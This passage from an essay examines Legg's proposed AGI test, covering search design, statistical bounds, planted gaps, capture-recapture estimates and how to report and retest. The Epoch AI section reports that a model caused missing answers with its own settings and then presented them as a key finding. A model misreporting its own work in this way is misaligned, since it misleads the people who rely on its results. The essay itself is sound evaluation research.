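The effects multiply. Suppose finding one failure once took 20 ideas, with four one-minute attempts at each, or 80 minutes of model time. If it now takes 2,000 ideas, with 20 ten-minute attempts at each, the total is about 6,700 hours. The developer can run 100 copies of the model at once and finish in under three days, but someone still has to think of the 2,000 ideas, and extra copies don't shorten the human trials.

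### The work that models still fail

The research group Epoch AI found failures everywhere simply by giving models its own staff's work, even though the points above suggest that a team could easily search for two months and find nothing. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe a round of tests published in October, with tasks such as planning research projects and designing graphics. They judged the results by the standards they apply to employees. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements.

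Hong and colleagues still count these tasks as failures because the group would have rejected or revised the same work from a person. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do.

The November round included newer models, and none of the six met the employee standard on any task. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gives GPT-6.2 Astra an average of 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. However, two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would.

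The models failed every task partly because of how Epoch chooses its tasks. In October, Hong and colleagues dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. If evaluators remove each task that a model learns to do, models will always fail all the remaining tasks.

### Would these failures count in Legg's test?

As they stand, these tasks wouldn't count as easy for humans. Epoch hires people who are good at research, and most adults couldn't plan a research project to its standard. If 50 members of the public tried the tasks, nearly all would probably fail too.

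But some of the mistakes involve abilities that most people have. GPT-6 Astra didn't realise that its own settings had caused the missing answers. A person who sets the oven too low for 11 of 50 cakes and finds them raw in the middle will usually suspect the oven before the recipes. A tester could build a simulated kitchen where people and the model choose the settings themselves, bake for an hour or two, and then say which recipes are bad. The question shouldn't mention the oven, because any good model would spot the problem if someone pointed to it, and the test is whether the model notices it on its own in the middle of a long job.

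Models may also fail at tasks that require taste. In October, Fable 5.1 crammed too much into a graphic despite having plenty of examples of Epoch's style, while a human designer produced a simple chart. Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. Most people can't design a good chart, but they can probably tell which of two charts is easier to read. To establish the right answer without relying on opinion, a tester could time one group of people as they look up facts in each chart. A second group and the model would then pick the easier chart from each pair. People may also favour their own work, so the comparison should include charts that the judges made themselves.

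### Are failures rare only where answers are easy to check?

Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones that need judgement. Results from other tests of long or messy work are similar. AA-Briefcase has 91 tasks from projects that last several weeks, with thousands of source files such as emails and meeting transcripts. Claude Fable 5, the best model at the time, met every requirement on 3% of them, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. On 31 of the tasks, no model scored above 50%.

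But meeting every requirement is a strict standard. If errors were independent, someone who met each of 20 requirements 95% of the time would meet all 20 on only 36% of tasks. A 3% success rate doesn't show a gap between people and models until a comparable group of people has tried the same files under the same rule.

Models are also improving at this kind of work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI agent completes a real freelance project, such as an animation or an architectural design, at least as well as a paid professional. The best result has risen from 2.5% at the index's release to 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The best agent still falls short of that standard on more than four projects in five, but because these are professional projects, a failure at one is little evidence that the agent can't do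 what people typically can.

Models probably improve fastest at tasks that are easy to check, because developers can grade millions of attempts automatically and train on the results. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* points out that even tests of professional work tend to use well-defined, self-contained tasks. In one task, the model receives a price list and has to prepare a quote for a customer buying medical equipment.

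This creates a problem for Legg's test. A failure case needs an answer that nobody can seriously dispute, so the testers will concentrate on the kind of task at which models are strongest. Mollick's experience shows why they might avoid other kinds of task. Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to turn a notoriously hard literature course from 1941 into something fun. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the next was a children's game about ringing bells. Mollick had to point out each problem, which the model then fixed within minutes. Mollick couldn't always tell whether the cause was a difference in taste, an unclear request or a weakness in the model, and a panel of judges would have the same difficulty.

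Testers can partly avoid this problem by leaving the task open-ended and measuring the result. For example, people and the model could each watch a video of a walk through an unfamiliar building and write directions for a stranger. Good directions can be written in many ways, but testers only need to record whether the stranger reaches the right room. If 90% of strangers arrive with directions from ordinary people and 60% with directions from the model, the judges have a clear result without agreeing on what good directions look like. Each attempt needs a real person to walk the route, so a team would have to start such studies in the first weeks of the search.

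## Interpreting a search that finds nothing

Twenty testers may search for eight weeks without confirming a failure even though the system still fails some easy human tasks. Software testers have long faced the same problem. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra warned in 1970 that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) agrees but argues that testers can estimate how likely they are to have missed something. Legg's test needs such an estimate because finding nothing doesn't show whether the search was thorough.

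### The rule of three

The simplest estimate uses only the length of the search. If testers find failures at an average rate of λ per tester-week, the chance that they find none in n tester-weeks is about e^(−λn). That chance falls to 5% when λn reaches 3. After a search that finds nothing, the 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore 3/n.

This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. Some surgeons were claiming that none of their patients had died. A surgeon who has done 160 operations without a death can't rule out a death rate of nearly 2%.

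For 160 tester-weeks, the same arithmetic gives a bound of 3/160, or about one find per 53 tester-weeks. If the true rate were higher, more than 95% of searches this long would find at least one failure.

When a search finds nothing, doubling the effort only halves the upper bound on the rate of finds. Ten testers working for four weeks could rule out only rates above one find per 13 tester-weeks. If 300 of Hassabis's experts worked full time for eight weeks, they could lower the bound to one find per 800 tester-weeks.

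An upper bound on the failure rate is also well above a best guess. If testers would find one failure per 231 tester-weeks on average, half of all searches of 160 tester-weeks would find nothing, so whether a system with that failure rate passes depends largely on luck.

Böhme describes Laplace's rule of succession, which gives a best guess of the chance that the next trial will find something. After n trials that found nothing, that chance is 1/(n + 2). After 160 empty tester-weeks, the chance of a find in the next tester-week is therefore 1/162, or about 0.6%. The rule assumes that, before the search, every rate between 0% and 100% was equally likely. On that assumption, a second search as long as the first would have about an even chance of finding something.

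Under the Jeffreys prior, another standard "neutral" assumption, the second search has only a 29% chance of finding a failure. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) warns that such assumptions can lead to conflicting conclusions when an event has never happened. It recommends using everything already known about the event, on the principle that "it is better to be candid than conservative".

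### Why the rate may not be constant

The rule of three requires independent trials with a constant probability of success, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary* points out. Tester-weeks meet neither condition, because a few testers are much better than the rest, people learn how the model behaves and later get tired, and they usually try their most obvious ideas first.

If the finds are independent, the bound holds for the *average* rate over the 160 tester-weeks, even if the rate varies from week to week. It may not hold for the next 160, when different testers might have better ideas or the same testers might run out of them.

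Dependence between testers is a more serious problem. If the members of each team talk so much that they all end up with the same ideas, the organisers have something closer to two trials than 160. Two trials that find nothing are compatible with a success rate as high as 78% per trial, since 0.22 × 0.22 is about 5%. In that extreme case, another team of ten could well find a failure that the first two teams missed.

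A search can also look finished just before it makes a breakthrough. Böhme ran a fuzzer, a program that feeds software random inputs, on a library that decodes images. After ten minutes it had run 70.5% of the library's code, and a statistical forecast was that this would rise to 71.7% in the next five minutes. It rose to 83.3%. The fuzzer builds new inputs from those that have already reached new code, so one lucky input can lead to many others that reach more of it. Human testers work in a similar way. If someone discovers in week nine that the model is confused by mirrors, the whole team may find failures within days.

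The bound of one per 53 tester-weeks is therefore best read as applying only to these testers, with these instructions and tools. Böhme similarly notes that a fuzzer's statistics cover only the inputs it can generate.

### Planting gaps to see what the testers miss

Organisers can measure how good a search is by planting some weaknesses and counting how many the testers find. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) traces the idea to Mills, who proposed it for software in 1972. *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* (Cameron, 2013) calls the share of planted faults that testers have found "seed-discovery effectiveness".

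For Legg's test, the organisers could train ten gaps into a copy of the frozen model, such as misreading clocks whose hands overlap or losing track of who is speaking in a three-way conversation. They would have to check that people can do each task and that the altered copy fails it. A separate team, with the same mix of people and the same eight weeks, would then search the copy without knowing about the gaps. This takes more work than planting gaps in the model that the main teams are searching, but it leaves the real system unchanged.

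Suppose the testers find seven of the ten gaps, and the organisers initially thought there was a 50% chance that the real system had one similar gap. Imagine 100 such systems. Fifty have a gap, and the search finds it in 35 of them and misses it in 15. The other 50 have no gap. The search therefore finds nothing in 65 systems, and 15 of those, or 23%, have a gap.

In general, if p is the initial probability of a gap and d is the chance that the search would find it, the probability after an empty search is

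p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Finding seven of ten planted gaps gives only a rough estimate of d. Its Wilson interval, calculated as for the cup task earlier, runs from about 40% to 89%, so the answer could be anywhere from 10% to 38%. Finding 28 of 40 planted gaps would narrow that range to between 15% and 31%, but someone would have to invent and check 40 gaps.

The initial probability matters even more than the measurement:

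| Initial chance of one similar gap | If the search finds 40% of gaps | If it finds 70% | If it finds 89% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 3% | 1% |
| 50% | 38% | 23% | 10% |
| 90% | 84% | 73% | 50% |

For the first system to reach this phase, a 90% starting chance of a gap seems more reasonable than 50%, because earlier systems have all had gaps of this kind. A search that finds nothing would then lower the chance to 73%. A second search would lower it to 45% if the new testers are equally good and their misses are independent of the first team's. People who disagree about the starting chance can use the same formula with their own number, so the organisers should publish the whole table.

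The calculation also assumes that there is at most one gap. If the organisers instead expect three on average, with the number following a Poisson distribution, the chance of at least one gap is 95% before the search. If testers who find 70% of gaps then find none, the expected number falls from 3 to 0.9, but the chance of at least one is still 59%.

Most importantly, the planted gaps have to be as hard to find as real ones. Briand and colleagues report an objection from 1984 that planted software defects are much easier to find than natural ones. The same could easily be true here, because the organisers can only plant gaps they have thought of, and fine-tuning may leave traces that testers can see inside the model. If real gaps are half as likely to be found as planted ones, d falls from 70% to 35%, and the 23% in the example becomes 39%.

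One remedy is to ask outsiders with unusual jobs or backgrounds to design the gaps. Another is to give the testers an older model with real weaknesses that researchers have documented but never publicised. *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a chapter in a software textbook, says such estimates rest on "troubling" assumptions but are still preferable to guessing. It recommends comparing estimates from different methods.

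### What overlap between the teams reveals

Two teams working separately can provide another estimate. Suppose the first team finds 12 distinct weaknesses, the second finds ten, and six are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's weaknesses, which suggests that it finds about half of all weaknesses. Its ten would then be about half of the total, so the total would be about 20. Together the teams found 16 (12 + 10 − 6), which leaves about four that neither found.

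As a formula, if the teams find n₁ and n₂ weaknesses and share m, the estimated total is

N = n₁n₂ / m

To estimate the size of a population with the Lincoln–Petersen estimator, ecologists catch some animals, mark and release them, and count how many animals in a second catch have marks. According to Briand and colleagues, Basin applied this method to two software testers in 1973, treating the defects the first tester found as the marked animals.

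The estimate is very uncertain because the numbers are so small. A 95% interval designed for small samples runs from about 17 to 31 weaknesses in total, so the teams could have missed anywhere from one to 15.

The estimate is also usually too low, because some weaknesses are easier to find than others. Both teams find the easy ones, so their lists overlap and few weaknesses seem to remain. Suppose the system has eight easy weaknesses and 40 hard ones, and each team has an 85% chance of finding each easy one and a 10% chance of finding each hard one. Each team would find about 11 on average, with about six in common, and the formula would give a total of about 19 when the true total is 48.

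Field data show the same bias. Grimm, Gruber and Henle (2014), in *Reliability of Different Mark-Recapture Methods for Population Size Estimation*, tested methods on a closely studied population of geckos living around huts in an Australian national park. In the first period they examined, researchers had caught 77 of a known 194 geckos. All but one of the methods gave totals that were too low for that period and the next. The gap can be large. *Estimating Animal Abundance in Ground Beef Batches Assayed with Molecular Markers* estimated how many animals had gone into a batch of mince. The simple formula gave 419, while a model that allowed for unequal chances gave 1,043.

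For software, Briand and colleagues tested several estimators using data from professional inspectors at NASA who had looked for known defects in requirements documents. The estimates tended to be too low, and no method was reliable with fewer than four inspectors. With three, even the method they recommend gave estimates that were typically 27% too low. *Evaluation of capture recapture models* reports estimates that were too low after one inspection of a document but too high after two.

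Two teams count as two inspectors, so organisers should also record which individual testers found each weakness. A method developed by the statistician Anne Chao then estimates a minimum total by adding f₁²/(2f₂) to the number found, where f₁ is the number of weaknesses that only one tester found and f₂ is the number that exactly two found. If eight of the 16 weaknesses had one finder and four had two, the estimated minimum would be 16 + 64/8 = 24, which raises the number unseen from four to eight.

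Testers who share ideas will find more of the same weaknesses, which makes the total number of weaknesses look smaller. Specialising reduces this overlap and makes the total look larger. So if the organisers assign people to different faculties to avoid crowding, both teams should cover the same faculties over the eight weeks.

### Learning from rejected candidates

A system with 16 confirmed weaknesses has already failed Legg's test, so the overlap is mainly useful for estimating how much work is left. If the search finds nothing, there are no confirmed weaknesses to put into the formula. But the testers will still have logged many model errors that the judges rejected, perhaps because people made them too or because the gap was under 20 percentage points. Organisers can use these errors to judge whether the testers were still finding new kinds of mistake when the search ended.

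Böhme does something similar with software. The fuzzer ran 973 million inputs through the image library in a week without crashing it, but Böhme could still count the paths that inputs took through the program. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared only once. The Good–Turing estimator divides 447 by 63.6 million, which puts the chance that the next input takes a new path at about one in 142,000. By 24 hours, the chance was one in 1.3 million. An input that caused a crash would also count as new, so a crash on the next input could be no more likely than that. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), a research roadmap, proposes this "discovery probability" as a measure of the remaining risk.

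In Legg's test, suppose the testers log 900 errors and someone sorts them into kinds. If 18 kinds appear only once, the chance that the next error is of a new kind is about 2%, and the testers have probably exhausted their current approach. If 270 kinds appear only once, the chance is about 30%, and the testers stopped while they were still learning a lot about the model. Both searches would end with no failures to report, but the second would be much weaker evidence.

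The person who sorts errors into kinds shouldn't know which result the organisers hope for, because splitting errors into finer kinds raises the figure. Reruns of the same question shouldn't count as separate errors, because a tester who repeats one question 500 times will make the search look complete.

### "For all practical purposes"

All these estimates leave some chance that a gap exists. Legg accepts this, but he thinks a gap that nobody can find hardly matters. He told Patel in 2023 that if people can't find one "with some effort", then "for all practical purposes, you have an AGI". On Google DeepMind's podcast in 2025, he limited the claim to "most practical purposes" and justified it by how hard the failure case is to find.

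A search that finds nothing is some evidence that the system is reliable in ordinary use. Testers spend all day trying to make it fail, which few ordinary users do, so a weakness that regularly affects ordinary work should show up in a long search by people who know that work. If the testers never find one, most users probably won't either, and they can rely on the system much as they would rely on a person.

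That inference fails when the testers share blind spots, as the professionals who used KataGo apparently did. Longer searches don't help with this. If the testers would never think to check for 30% of possible gaps, even an endless search can find only 70% of them. Someone who put the chance of a gap at 50% before the search could then lower it only to about 23% if the search found nothing.

A task that never occurs to a team of 20 may be part of the daily routine of a beekeeper, a court interpreter or someone looking after a parent with dementia. Someone defending Legg could answer that a weakness nobody thinks of won't trouble anyone, but this assumes that users have the same blind spots as the testers. Including two members of the public in each team of ten helps, but they can't represent everyone.

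*Users also make far more attempts than any team.* The 20 testers can send 800,000 short queries. If these resemble ordinary users' requests and none of them triggers a hidden gap, then by the rule of three, up to one request in 267,000 could still trigger one. At that upper limit, someone who makes ten requests a day would trigger a gap every 73 years on average, but a service that handles a billion requests a day would run into one about 3,750 times a day.

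Both figures describe the same system, and whether the gap matters depends on who is using it. Legg is right that such a gap is negligible for an individual user, but a hospital group or government that uses the system on behalf of millions of people has to plan for it. The calculation is only a rough guide to real use, because testers' queries aren't a random sample of what users ask. Testers concentrate on likely trouble spots, so users may see fewer failures there than the bound implies, but testers may have barely tried other areas.

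A third difficulty is that *rare failures can be expensive*. An error that happens once in a million uses and costs $10 million has an expected cost of $10 per use, while one that happens once in 100 uses and costs $50 has an expected cost of 50 cents per use. Both count as one failure, but a search is much more likely to find the $50 error.

People who want the system to fail can exploit even a rare failure. The researcher who learned the trick for beating the Go program KataGo could repeat it in game after game. Copies of a model also share their weaknesses. If one accountant misreads an unusual invoice, a colleague may catch it, but a thousand copies of the same model would probably all misread it the same way.

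Legg has a good reply to this last group of worries. He never meant minimal AGI to certify that a system is safe. He told Google DeepMind in an interview that he thinks of AGI as a historical point in time, when machines belong "in a similar category" to human intelligence. People also have rare, serious lapses, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. Legg also said in the interview that society needs to know a system's strengths and weaknesses, because a weakness in an otherwise very capable system can cause harm.

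Legg's argument therefore supports calling the system minimal AGI more strongly than it supports relying on the system. If the testers found most of the gaps planted for them but no real ones, it would be reasonable to stop arguing about whether the machine can do what people typically do, at least until someone finds a counterexample. An airline that wants to use the system for maintenance checks would still need to test it on those checks, many more times than Legg's testers could.

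### Chollet's criterion

François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, has proposed a similar criterion without a time limit. He thinks AGI will have arrived once it is "simply impossible" to devise a task that is easy for ordinary people but hard for AI systems. The criterion appears in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), a post about o3's score on the first version of the benchmark. Chollet did not consider o3 to be AGI, because it still failed some very easy tasks.

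Legg has one team spend a month or two looking for tasks that people find easy and the AI fails, while Chollet's wording covers anyone looking at any time. Greg Kamradt told Scientific American that there is no AGI as long as ARC Prize "or humanity in general" can still find such problems. Widening the search answers the objection that testers may share blind spots, because people everywhere are less likely than 20 testers to all overlook the same thing.

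Chollet's version requires that such tasks be impossible to create, which nobody can ever show, so a system could go without a verdict indefinitely. Legg's version gives an answer by a fixed date but risks passing a system too early. A practical compromise is to treat each of Legg's searches as a measurement of how close people are to Chollet's "impossible". If successive searches by fresh teams take 20, then 150, then more than 160 tester-weeks to find a failure, failures are clearly getting harder to find, even though it's unclear when finding one would become impossible.

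Chollet's criterion also needs the tasks to be tested on ordinary people. He predicted in the same post that a "smart human" would score over 95% on ARC-AGI-2 without training, but the average person in ARC Prize's later tests scored 66%. Without such testing, someone could keep producing "easy" tasks that AI fails indefinitely by making them harder for everyone.

ARC Prize's post on GPT-6 Astra formally defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, "as efficiently as a human can". A system that could learn every task people can do, but needed ten times as much practice, would fail this definition. Under Legg's rule, it would fail only if a tester chose a task that allowed only limited practice.

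### What the report should state

A headline such as "Experts fail to find a flaw in two months" leaves out almost everything a reader needs. A short official statement could read:

Twenty testers spent a total of 160 tester-weeks looking for failures in version X with harness Y. They submitted 84 candidate failures, and the judges confirmed none. If finds were independent, the average rate of confirmed failures was below one per 53 tester-weeks, with 95% confidence. A comparable team found 7 of 10 planted gaps.

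The full report should add enough detail for someone else to repeat the search or dispute it:

- **The system:** hashes of the weights, harness and settings, including the reasoning effort. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show why. ARC Prize now publishes results for both harnesses and labels each one.
- **The rule:** the comparison group, the threshold for "typically", the minimum gap and the tasks that the organisers excluded, with proof that they fixed these before the search.
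- **The effort:** who the testers were, the hours they actually spent searching, their instructions, and how many queries and long sessions they used. If illness reduced the 160 tester-weeks to 130, the bound is one find per 43.
- **The coverage:** the number of attempts in each of the ten faculties and the length of the longest task that the judges could have confirmed. Two hundred attempts at visual puzzles and three at conversation say little about conversation.
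- **The planted gaps:** who designed them, how many the testers found, and what the missed ones had in common.
- **The rejected candidates:** how many there were, why the judges rejected each one, and how many kinds of error appeared only once.

The rejected candidates deserve the most space in the write-up. If people succeed at a task 78% of the time and the model never does, the task would miss an 80% threshold, but many readers would still want to know about it. Publishing such cases also lets readers who define "typically" differently draw their own conclusions.

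The 95% figure is how often a search of this length would find a failure if failures were easier to find than the bound allows. The report therefore shouldn't claim that the system has no gaps, or that it is 95% certain to have none. Calculating the probability that it has none requires an initial probability, which the report should state.

### When to test again

The verdict applies only to the version the testers searched. ARC Prize noted in an update that OpenAI had confirmed the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different version from the one that produced the famous score four months earlier. A reader who saw only the name would have assumed the result still applied.

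Strictly, any change to the weights, harness or settings creates a new system. But developers may update a model every few weeks, and nobody can organise an eight-week search each time. The amount of retesting should depend on how much has changed:

| Change | Minimum retest |
|---|---|
| New servers or prices, with identical hashes | None beyond an outsider's check of the hashes |
| New harness or settings, same weights | Standard battery, all rejected candidates, and a two-week search |
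| Further training of the same model | The same, but with a four-week search and new planted gaps |
| New base model | The full test |

These periods are a judgement. A two-week search by 20 testers gives 40 tester-weeks, which on their own can rule out only rates above one find per 13 tester-weeks. The organisers can add the original 160 tester-weeks only if they have good reason to think the update didn't create new weaknesses. Rerunning the rejected candidates takes little effort and provides some evidence of this, because an update that damages the model is likely to turn some of its narrow passes into clear failures.

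A developer that fails the test will want to fix the weakness and try again. Each new attempt is another chance to pass by luck. If testers would find one failure per 100 tester-weeks, a search of 160 tester-weeks has a 20% chance of finding nothing. If the developer submits five slightly different versions with the same failure rate, there is a 68% chance that at least one passes.

Organisers should register every run in advance and publish all the results. Suppose testers found six confirmed failures in four earlier versions over a total of 640 tester-weeks, and none in the fifth version over 160. If the developer only patched the six known failures, a sceptic can reasonably pool all five runs and estimate one failure per 133 tester-weeks. If the developer rebuilt the system's memory or vision, the earlier runs are less relevant, but the developer should have to explain why. Each retest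 also needs some new testers and unused tasks, because the developer has seen the failures from the previous run.

A failure confirmed at any time after the search ends overturns the verdict, even if the system hasn't changed. Once the system is public, millions of users are in effect continuing the search, so organisers should give them somewhere to report failures. If someone submits a task that meets the original rule, the judges should confirm the failure by giving fresh versions of the task to the archived copy of the system and to a new group of people.
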